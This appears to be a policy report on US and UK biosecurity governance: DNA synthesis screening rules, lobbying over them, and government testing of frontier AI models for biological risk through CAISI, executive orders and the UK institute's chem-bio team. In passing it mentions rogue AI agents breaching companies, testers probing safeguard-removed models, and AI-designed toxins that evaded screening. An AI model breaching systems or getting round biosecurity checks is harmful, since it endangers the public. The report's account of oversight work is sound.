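OSTP built its framework on the 2023 guidance and added the funding condition that the advisory board had recommended in 2006. The first stage required suppliers to screen sequences of 200 nucleotides or more from 26 April 2025. The second would lower the minimum to 50 from 13 October 2026. Suppliers would then also have to look for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if they came from no listed organism, and for short pieces that a customer could join into something dangerous. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes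 both stages.

Suppliers attested to their own compliance. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework* is a typical example, a short paragraph in which the company "self-attests" to following the framework. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Manufacturers* (2024) explains that makers of benchtop synthesisers had similar duties: they had to publish an attestation, report suspicious orders for machines and protect their data. The Johns Hopkins centre also kept a public list of the companies that had attested, so a university did part of the administrative work for a government rule.

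In February 2024, NIST announced that it would develop safety tools for synthetic biology with EBRC, a nonprofit research consortium. EBRC therefore worked directly with the agency that would later write the standards, which gave it a more direct channel than a public comment. NIST later compared screening tools on a standard set of test sequences. EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), a study of the whole system, appeared two months before the first stage of the framework was due. It isn't clear which of EBRC's ideas NIST adopted.

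### A new order and a fifteen-month delay

Nine days after the first stage was due to begin, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order mostly concerns "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could make a pathogen more harmful or easier to transmit. It told OSTP to revise or replace the screening framework within 90 days and to include ways to enforce it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), the order also asked for a strategy to govern research that receives no federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. By one estimate, about a quarter of American research on human pathogens is privately funded.

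OSTP missed its August 2025 deadline by fifteen months. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a *Washington Post* report published before the new policy appeared, links the delay to a loss of staff. Former officials said the Biden White House had built a biosecurity team of up to 30 people. After Trump returned, the team shrank so much that at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity. A small, changing group filled in, including a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field.

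A White House official replied that the old policy had been inadequate and technically limited despite the staff devoted to it, and that the administration was strengthening it and had been developing policy for over a year. The official did not address the questions about staffing. The former officials spoke anonymously, and some had worked for Biden, but three of them agreed that the White House had at times had nobody dedicated to the subject. The criticism of the old framework is fair on self-attestation, but it doesn't explain why work the President wanted done in 90 days took a year and a half. The loss of staff is a plausible cause, although no one who worked on the new text has said so publicly.

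Suppliers did not know which rules applied during the delay. Epstein and colleagues describe the 2024 requirements as "countermanded". The health department wrote on its web page only that agencies would revise or replace the framework. Yet *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) treated the second stage as still due on 13 October 2026 and noted that the guidance promised for it had not appeared. The replacement came about three weeks after that date.

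AI companies still had access to the government in this period. In July 2025 OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts at its headquarters to discuss biological defence, and in 2026 it gave the White House and half a dozen agencies a series of briefings on biological risk. The White House may have relied more on such briefings because it lacked its own specialists. But there is no sign that OpenAI affected the terms of the screening policy.

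### What NSTM-6 requires

The new policy, NSTM-6, requires anyone who receives federal life-science funding, directly or through another grantee, to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from certified "Adherent Suppliers". To qualify, a supplier must use a NIST-verified screener on every order of 50 or more nucleotides, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. According to NTI's summary, published a week after the policy, NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them, and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past their checks.

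The rules on benchtop machines are now stricter. A machine must reject any job that a verified screener has not authorised, and it may work offline only under conditions that NIST has verified. Buyers also face heavier penalties. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Compliance also affects payment under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

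The table compares ARI's detailed July 2025 submission with the framework it criticised and the policy that followed.

| | 2024 framework | ARI's request, July 2025 | NSTM-6, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shortest sequence screened** | 200 nucleotides, then 50 from October 2026 | 50 by October 2025 | 50 |
| **Proof of screening** | The supplier's own statement | Audits and test orders by accredited private assessors | NIST verifies screeners and tests both screeners and suppliers |
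| **Benchtop machines** | Makers attest and report suspicious buyers | Machines transmit logs of what they make; makers check buyers | Machines refuse jobs that a verified screener has not authorised |
| **Orders split between suppliers** | Suppliers look for pieces that fit together, from October 2026 | A shared database that protects customers' data | Screeners report flagged orders to federal authorities; NTI mentions no shared database |
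| **Buyers covered** | Recipients of federal life-science money | Recipients of any federal research money, then the whole market by law | Recipients of federal life-science money |
| **Regular review** | Not specified in the guides | Every two years, by law | At least every four years |

The policy set a minimum length of 50 nucleotides, as ARI wanted, but the 2024 framework already included that number, and ARI had asked only for an earlier date. ARI also supported holding whole institutions responsible, which was already part of Trump's order. Its strongest claim to influence concerns self-attestation. ARI argued that the government should test suppliers' performance, and NSTM-6 provides for such tests. However, the order had already required enforcement two months before ARI wrote, and ARI's more distinctive idea, a competitive market of private assessors, does not appear in NTI's summary.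 ARI also asked OSTP to secure money for NIST's work, but the policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

NSTM-6 is closer to the advisory board's 2006 report than to ARI's submission or EBRC's request for regular updates. It includes common standards, record-keeping, customer checks and a funding condition, all of which the board had recommended twenty years earlier, so it is hard to give any group that lobbied in 2025 much credit for the basic design. The groups may have had more effect on how much priority officials gave to testing, but the available documents are not enough to establish this.

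Other specialists welcomed the policy but pointed to gaps in it. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports *Science*'s interviews with three of them. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worried that someone could still split an order among several suppliers in pieces below the minimum length. Gronvall noted that the machine rules apply only to new equipment. The policy encourages makers to buy back or exchange older machines but doesn't require it. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, because people can alter DNA without ordering it and pandemics can start naturally.

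Another gap is screening by foreign suppliers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide show publicly that they screen. American rules can reach some foreign suppliers, because those that want American customers have to comply. Ishan Mehta and Hopkins, both of the Johns Hopkins centre, estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 per cent of purchases and that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. A rule limited to federally funded buyers would presumably reach fewer orders.

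### Why AI companies asked for a law on DNA

In an open letter on 3 June 2026, when OSTP's policy was ten months late, the heads of several AI companies and other signatories asked Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for all suppliers. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, describes the signatories in *Open Letter* as life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials. They argued that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept most people from making biological weapons. They considered screening one of the most effective and least restrictive safeguards available, and wanted uniform rules because voluntary screening does not cover every supplier. According to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*, they called this "a rare moment of agreement" among groups often at odds.

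The letter alone does not establish why the AI companies favour a law on DNA screening. They may sincerely believe that screening works. They may also prefer a rule that someone else would have to follow, and a law on DNA might make a law on models seem less urgent.

One test of the suspicion is whether the companies that would pay for the rule object to it, and mostly they don't. Synthesis executives signed the letter, and ARI notes that the industry's screening consortium has endorsed legislation that goes beyond federal funding. Suppliers that do not screen now have the most to lose, and a law would probably also be harder on small firms. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large suppliers can bear the cost of compliance more easily, and they recommend public NIST standards and a bigger market in outside screening services so that smaller companies do not have to build their own systems.

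Another test of the suspicion is whether the AI companies accept rules for themselves. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice and Meta did not, so the suspicion fits Meta better than the other four. Several companies also restrict what their models will say about biology, which has some drawbacks for their customers. Researchers complained that Anthropic's restrictions on its most powerful model were too strict, and the company loosened them in 2026. That example is evidence both for and against the suspicion, because the company did restrict its model, but a company can relax its own restrictions whenever it likes, while a DNA supplier could not relax a legal duty to screen.

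The AI companies' argument also has some merit, whatever their motives. A check on DNA orders works whichever model the customer used, including models that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI said in July 2026 that leading Chinese models, which are freely available, lacked the protections that American companies had built. OpenAI competes with the makers of those models, so it has a reason to say this, but no American rule on OpenAI's own models would affect the Chinese ones. A screening law would at least cover anyone who needs DNA from a supplier that sells in the United States. Self-interest probably explains why AI executives found the letter easy to sign, but it is a poor explanation for the proposal itself, which biosecurity advisers had made before most of these companies existed.

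In the five months before NSTM-6 came out, Congress did not pass the law the signatories wanted. The new policy includes record-keeping, as they had urged, but suppliers had already been keeping records under earlier guidance. The policy does not meet their main request, which was to cover the whole market.

### The bills in Congress

Extending screening requirements to private buyers requires legislation. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on 29 January 2026. According to Mehta and Hopkins, it is the first bipartisan bill to require private-sector screening. It would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require suppliers to screen both orders and customers. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, it would also create a "sandbox" at NIST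 for testing biosecurity tools and order a review of federal biosecurity powers, followed by a plan to fill the gaps.

The bill is closer to ARI's submission than NSTM-6 is. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, describes a system of "conformity assessment" with audits and adversarial tests for every supplier selling to American customers. ARI had used the same term six months earlier and asked for the same kinds of tests. The bill's drafters may have drawn on ARI's submission, but "conformity assessment" is a standard term in product regulation.

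The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI sees strengths in both bills and wants the sponsors to merge them. NTI's preferred version would cover every supplier, reseller and maker of benchtop machines, whether or not the buyer has federal money, and would include sales to foreign customers. Commerce would have to write binding rules within a year and review them every two years, the interval ARI had proposed. NIST would test screeners against sequences designed by AI. Microsoft researchers showed the need for such tests in October 2025, when they used AI to create digital versions of thousands of toxins that existing screening systems missed, and then patched the gaps.

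A narrower bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would have NIST develop standards for accurate and secure screening but would not require anyone to screen. Legislators in New York and California have also introduced screening bills. Support for screening is broad, but Mehta and Hopkins point out that Congress has been passing very few bills and that disputes between committees can stop even bipartisan ones. The signatories of the June letter wanted a law in the current session, but by November NTI was aiming for early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027.

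### The research policy of July 2026

Executive Order 14292 also required OSTP to replace the 2024 policy on risky biological research within 120 days. The new policy appeared in July 2026, about ten months late. According to the health department's summary in Homeland Security Newswire, the policy assesses research by its possible consequences instead of by a short list of pathogens, and requires researchers, institutions and agencies to identify the riskiest projects before the government funds them. Some scientists have complained that it is vague and could hinder legitimate work.

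The policy does not prohibit purely computational work unless an "entity of concern" is involved. The executive order behind it had already singled out foreign entities in "countries of concern" when it told agencies to stop funding dangerous research abroad. A federally funded American biologist can therefore use a design tool to write a new viral sequence without breaking the prohibition, but must use a certified supplier to have it made. The exemption suits academic scientists who build or use design tools, as well as an administration that came to office wanting to remove barriers to AI, but neither group is documented as having pushed for it. It also increases the reliance on screening, because a DNA order may be the first point at which anyone outside the laboratory looks at the sequence.

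## US testing of frontier AI models after 2025

After President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, AI companies no longer had to tell the Commerce Department about their largest models or report the results of testing whether those models could help with biological weapons. As of late November 2026, no federal rule had replaced that requirement. The government now tests models that companies volunteer, mostly through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. Biosecurity specialists argued publicly for such testing in 2025. A year later, after briefing the leading AI companies, officials negotiated a second arrangement that covers only hacking.

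### The AI Action Plan and its 10,000 comments

Three days after the revocation, Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan. OSTP sought public comment, including from academia, industry groups, and state, local and tribal governments (White House, 2025), and published the replies in April 2025. IFP, a think tank that used AI to turn the replies into a searchable database, counts 10,068 of them.

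Several commenters made similar requests on biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the AI Safety Institute "or its equivalent" to develop biosecurity tests for AI models, wording that suggests the centre was not sure the institute would survive. The centre also wanted the administration to preserve the 2024 framework on DNA screening. NTI asked for stronger screening and a bigger role for the institute, including on biological risks. ARI wanted the institute to keep the White House informed about models with advanced biological and cyber capabilities.

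AI companies also commented, both individually and through their joint non-profit, the Frontier Model Forum (*FMF Response*, 2025). Anthropic (2025) submitted its comment on 6 March. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Warns White House*, the company asked for models to be tested for biosecurity and cybersecurity risks before deployment, and warned that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model had become better at supporting some aspects of biological weapons development.

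The plan came out in July 2025. CSET's *Trump’s Plan for AI* names its authors as Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then Trump's adviser on AI; and Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State, who was also acting as national security adviser. The White House's *America’s AI Action Plan* (2025) has a short section called "Invest in Biosecurity", with three recommendations:

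- Institutions with federal research money should have to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and check customers, and the government should enforce this instead of relying on suppliers' word.
- OSTP should bring government and industry together to design a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.
- CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions should build and maintain AI evaluations related to national security.

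The third recommendation repeats, word for word, a sentence from the plan's previous section on testing frontier models (the most capable ones). That section also directs CAISI to evaluate these models for national security risks, together with their developers and with agencies that have expertise in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It argues that because American models are ahead, foreign adversaries will soon have the dangerous capabilities found in them.

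Two of the commenters have claimed some credit. In *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, Melissa Hopkins describes the screening requirement as one of the Johns Hopkins centre's main recommendations. She also notes that its funding condition and call for enforcement mirror Executive Order 14292, which Trump had signed two months earlier. Trump had therefore already decided on the policy, and on replacing the framework that the centre wanted to preserve. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations reflect its comment. This is loosely true of testing, but the plan makes testing a partnership with developers and does not require it before a model's release.

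Data sharing between suppliers, which could reveal orders split among them, is the most distinctive of the three recommendations. Hopkins says her centre had recommended a sharing mechanism for the revised screening framework, and she suggests that a third party hold the data so that suppliers cannot see one another's orders. ARI and George Church made similar proposals, so the idea had several possible sources. NSTM-6 apparently leaves it out, so it seems to have got no further than the plan.

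The comments may have mattered more for the institute's survival. In June 2025, a month before the plan, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the institute as CAISI. According to the House Science Committee (2026), he told it to conduct unclassified evaluations of risks such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. By then, specialists and at least one large AI company had asked the administration to keep such federal testing, though Lutnick does not appear to have credited any of them.

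### CAISI's agreements with companies

CAISI cannot require companies to submit models for testing, so it depends on agreements with them. Its predecessor signed the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had by then renegotiated the older agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. Meta is not among the five companies.

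Agreements between AI developers and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) let government scientists examine models before and after public release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, which lets testers see what a model could do if someone got past its refusals. Experts from across government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

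The announcement refers to "national security-related capabilities and risks", which would include biological weapons under Lutnick's instructions, but it doesn't mention biology or say how many of the 40 evaluations dealt with biological weapons. Outsiders can therefore establish that CAISI is responsible for testing for biological risk and has the access to do it, but they can learn very little about what it has found.

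Hopkins wanted CAISI to concentrate its testing on risks that could lead to a pandemic, because dozens of narrow tests would be expensive and draw attention to lesser harms. AI companies already run many such tests themselves. She also wanted CAISI to hire people who know both AI and biology instead of generalists.

### An order about hacking

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Most of it concerns the defence of computer systems in government, banks, hospitals and utilities. Section 3 covers new AI models and is the closest thing to a successor to Biden's reporting requirement.

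| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Those above a compute threshold, which was lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences | "Covered frontier models", which reach a set level on a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" |
| **Who draws the line** | The Secretary of Commerce | The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting White House and cybersecurity officials |
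| **Legal force** | Compulsory | Voluntary; the section authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance |
| **What the government gets** | Reports on training, security and red-team tests | The model itself, for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners" |
| **Biology** | Companies had to report any tests for help with biological weapons | Not mentioned |

The newer order offers the government more in one respect, because officials who have the model can run tests that the developer didn't think of or chose not to run. But a developer can decline to give them the model. The 30-day period also ends when the developer releases the model to selected partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who may get it well before the public does.

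The order does not explain why the definition leaves out biology, but the most likely reason is the event that prompted the order. Anthropic had developed a model called Mythos and withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software. According to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026), the White House took up the order after Mythos appeared, and officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the wording. They briefed the leading AI companies on it. Press accounts of those weeks mention no biosecurity specialists.

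Early access is also more useful against cyberattacks than against disease. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before criminals do can use it to find and repair holes in its systems, but a hospital with the same head start could not protect its patients from a new virus, because a vaccine takes much longer than a month to develop and make. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work, which fits a focus on cyberattacks. The order does not name the health or energy departments, although it lets other agencies join "as appropriate".

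Officials may also have thought that biology was covered elsewhere, by CAISI's evaluations and the coming policy on DNA orders. That would be a reasonable division of labour, but there is no public evidence that anyone planned it. The framework still focused on hacking when the White House finalised it in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Those breaches must have strengthened the case for putting hacking first.

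For chatbots the omission may matter little, since a general-purpose model that is excellent at hacking is often among the best at biology too, and the government would already have access to it. The omission matters more for biological design tools, because a model trained on genomes will not pass a hacking benchmark. Hopkins's example is Evo 2, the largest biological model when she wrote. Its training took 2.25×10^24 operations, about 22 times the Biden order's threshold for biological models but only about 2% of its general threshold. A company training such a model would probably have had to report it in 2024, but has no federal duty to do so now. Hopkins wants CAISI to offer tests to the few design tools that pose risks comparable to those of frontier systems. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, also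 recommends that CAISI evaluate them.

### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier version on 21 May with AI executives present. The leaked draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model. Fortune reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support, though other reports say that technology companies had pushed for 14 days. Trump called off the signing hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

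Reporters disagree about who persuaded Trump not to sign the AI executive order. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) says that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta all spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. The Washington Post reported that calls from the three men changed his mind. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* adds that they found allies at the National Economic Council and on the Vice President's staff. All of these accounts rely at least partly on unnamed sources. Musk called the Post's story false and said that Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. Pigman's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (AFP, 2026) reports that Meta said the same of Zuckerberg. Both sides could be right about when the calls took place if Trump had made up his mind early on Thursday.

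The evidence on Sacks is better. Politico and other outlets reported that he called the President on Thursday morning, surprising White House staff who believed he supported the order. He worried that a voluntary review could later become compulsory. He had also said on his podcast that approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because companies were already keeping models like Mythos from the public. Sacks had co-written the Action Plan, which called for government evaluation of frontier models, so he presumably objected to this particular scheme.

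According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, the version Trump signed twelve days later differs from the draft in two notable ways. The window shrank from 90 days to 30, and consultation with NIST now goes through the Secretary of Commerce. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, considers this a minor win for the industry and thinks Sacks gained a delay but lost the larger fight. Fear of a compulsory system led to no visible change, because the draft already ruled out mandatory licensing.

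The shortening of the window is the best-documented change in any of the American texts, because a leaked draft can be compared with the final order. The comparison shows that industry pressure very probably shortened the window, but not whose pressure it was or why the White House settled on 30 days. None of the reported objections concerned biology, but one concerned foreign testing. A source told Axios that a 90-day window might stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own safety tests, as Britain's institute does.

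### OpenAI's briefings

AI companies also talk directly to officials about biology. The Washington Post's report on the loss of biosecurity staff at the White House cited OpenAI's July 2025 meeting with government experts and its 2026 briefings on biological risk. The Action Plan came out the same month as the meeting, but no evidence connects the two, and the briefings left no public record to compare with later policy.

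There is a good case for this channel. Companies have their models months before anyone else, along with the results of their own tests. They can also see what people ask their chatbots to do, which outside testers cannot. Anthropic's warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet came from its own tests.

The case against relying on OpenAI's briefings is that the government would be getting its evidence from a company it might regulate. OpenAI decides which results to present and how to explain them, and officials without specialist colleagues will find it hard to notice what is missing. A company might play down a danger to avoid new rules, or exaggerate it to justify restrictions that would hurt rivals with freely downloadable models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should accept the outputs of high-stakes AI entirely on "institutional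 faith", without verifiable evidence. The same standard could apply to a company's briefing.

CAISI is supposed to supply that check, but it is now struggling. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* reports that it has stopped publishing its regular assessments and that Congress began asking about the halt in August 2026. Its director was dismissed within days of being hired in April, a replacement left after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in. Former officials say that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, far below its British counterpart's. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so these details should be treated with some caution, but they are consistent with how little CAISI has said about biology.

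The partnership between the data company Scale AI and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) published its first benchmark in the autumn. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the test, DualChem, which Scale AI created to help agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It does not cover biology.

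### The White House accord and a bill in Congress

Biology returned in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, but only as one word in a list. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes the accord's promise to monitor models during training and deployment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, but no synthesis company, scientist or biosecurity specialist did.

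Signatories also promise an internal team to check that these controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could check for biological risk quite differently and both comply. The reports go to the company's own directors, whereas under Biden's order the Commerce Department received the test results. Having an outside auditor is still better than relying on a company's unchecked word. The accord also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

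Raj Panjabi considers such promises inadequate. In *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official* (Panjabi, 2026), published ten days after the accord, he asks for clear triggers for action before a crisis. The accord has no such triggers. A company that found its model could help a novice make a pathogen would have to remedy the problem, but the accord sets no level of risk at which the company must stop or call the government.

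The American AI Security Act comes closer to what Panjabi wants. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, safety tests and deployment plans before release. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace the NSA's review.

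The bill would restore biology to the list and make testing compulsory for the first time, since even Biden's order required companies only to report. It would give the decision on release to the NSA, which specialises in signals intelligence and would presumably have to borrow biologists from elsewhere in government. Reviews would last 30 days, extendable by another 30, and release would generally depend on the developer following the NSA's recommendations. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The bill has gone to two House committees.

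## The UK AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team

The AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the British government set up in 2023 to evaluate the most capable AI models. Its chemical and biological team writes tests for these models, studies how much the models help people in laboratories, and reports to officials and AI companies. Outside experts have influenced this work mainly by working on it as staff or contractors, so the evidence about them comes from progress reports and job advertisements. Much of the American evidence came from testimony and published comments.

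### The Taskforce's advisers and contractors

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the Taskforce's chair in June 2023 and reported to both the Prime Minister and the science secretary. At the time, the science department employed one researcher in frontier AI. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) named seven members of an advisory board in its first progress report.

Three members of the Frontier AI Taskforce's advisory board were senior national security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; Matt Collins, the Deputy National Security Adviser for intelligence, defence and security; and Alex van Someren, the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, who had been a venture capitalist. Two were AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Paul Christiano, who had led a team at OpenAI. The others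 were Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, and Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's joint representative for the AI Safety Summit in autumn 2023.

The Taskforce did not describe any of the seven as a biosecurity specialist. It chose Stokes-Lampard for her knowledge of how doctors and patients use AI. The security officials may have known a good deal about biological weapons, but their short biographies don't mention the subject. Even so, the Taskforce opened its first progress report by warning that AI systems better at modelling biology "could escalate biosecurity threats". It had taken up biology before it announced a contract with any biosecurity firm, which suggests that no contractor put the subject on its agenda.

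By 30 October 2023 the taskforce had 11 specialist partners, with expertise "across biosecurity, cybersecurity and deceptive behaviour", according to Hogarth's second progress report, *Frontier AI Taskforce*. Two had a record in biosecurity: RAND and Gryphon Scientific, an American consultancy whose founder, Rocco Casagrande, had briefed White House officials. The other nine worked mainly on AI, computer security or the social effects of technology: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, Apollo Research, Trail of Bits, Advai, Faculty, OpenMined and the Collective Intelligence Project.

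The government hired Gryphon, Advai and Faculty in October. According to North East Technology Park's copy of the official notice, *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), their contracts covered "how AI systems can improve human capabilities in specialised fields". This is close to a definition of uplift, which the institute's best-known biological study later examined.

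RAND's team included Jeff Alstott, who testified to the US Senate twelve days after the Taskforce announced the partnership, so RAND was helping both governments that autumn. A paid contract is better evidence of influence than a seat at a consultation, because the government wanted the work enough to buy it. But the progress reports do not state which biological tests RAND or Gryphon wrote, or whether the institute still uses them.

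### Access to the companies' models

The Taskforce could not test unreleased models without their developers' consent. In June 2023 several large AI companies promised the government "early and deeper access". In November nine companies agreed at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park to work with governments on testing new models before and after release. On the summit's second day the science secretary wrote to a House of Lords committee about making the Taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, AISI's original name (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*).

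The institute had begun testing AI models before their release by February 2024. In his third progress report, *AI Safety Institute*, Hogarth (2024) named two priorities for work on misuse: chemical and biological capabilities, and offensive hacking. By then the institute had more than 20 partners, including FutureHouse, an American research organisation that builds AI for biology. In AISI's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that May, Hogarth wrote that the institute had tested one frontier model before its release and that the leading companies were showing "real engagement".

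The institute's access to models has been narrower than the government first described. In 2023 the Taskforce expected "deep model access", so that its researchers would not be constrained in their evaluations. By the end of 2025 companies were giving the institute access through an API, which let it send requests to models that stayed on the companies' computers. Some of these models were unreleased or had different safeguards from the public versions, but the institute often could not fine-tune them (train them further on chosen examples). It acknowledges that tests without fine-tuning may underestimate what an attacker could get out of a model, since a determined attacker could fine-tune one that is freely downloadable.

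AISI's work with some companies goes beyond testing their models. For example, it has signed a memorandum of understanding with Google DeepMind on joint research, which gives the institute more expertise and a closer relationship with a company whose models it evaluates.

### Whom the team hires

Hogarth measured the Taskforce's growth by its researchers' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from 3 to 50, then to 150 by October 2023 and 168 by January 2024. The measure left out experience in biology. It suited a unit that was trying to recruit from AI companies, and it suggests that biological expertise at first came mostly from contractors.

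The team has since brought that expertise in-house. AISI's job advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, with a closing date of 6 September 2026, lists the team's members as machine learning researchers and engineers, software engineers, virologists and bacteriologists, behavioural scientists, biosecurity experts, policy specialists and generalists. The institute plans to expand the range and complexity of the team's work "hugely" over the following year and to work more closely with AI companies, the biotechnology and pharmaceutical industries, and the security services.

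The person who gets this job will study biological design tools, testing what the models can do, checking whether good results on a computer lead to anything in a laboratory, and investigating safeguards such as restricted access and monitoring. They will also help decide which new models the institute investigates. Candidates need direct experience of such models and enough biology to judge whether an evaluation makes scientific sense. For the physical side of the work, the scientist can use published experiments, expert reviewers and, "where appropriate", outside laboratories, as well as the institute's own facilities. The British institute was already recruiting someone to test biological design tools while Hopkins and CSIS were still asking CAISI to do so in the United States.

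For a second post, *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, AISI asks for a doctorate in virology, microbiology or a related field, or equivalent experience. The virologist will design evaluations and distinguish AI models' scientifically meaningful answers from those that merely sound plausible. The institute wants someone who can reason about tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that is hard to learn from text. It values experience at the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence, the UK Health Security Agency, universities, AI companies or biotechnology firms. Scientists in both posts will write briefings for senior government decision-makers.

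Most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000. Each scientist must get security clearance and later undergo Developed Vetting, a deeper check that typically requires about ten years' residence in the UK. Candidates state on the application forms whether they are citizens of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia or New Zealand, the five countries in the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance. The job described in AISI's *Engineering Lead, Chem-Bio* is open only to British nationals and includes extending the team's work on secure computers.

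Hiring scientists has advantages over consulting them through a public comment period. A virologist on the staff can see unreleased models and classified information, object to a bad test before anyone runs it, and spend months on a question that a commenter would answer in a page. But vetting excludes many people. A scientist who recently moved to Britain, or who won't accept limits on publishing, probably can't join. People who dispute that AI raises biological risk also seem less likely to apply to a team that exists to study that risk, so its advice may come from a narrower range of people.

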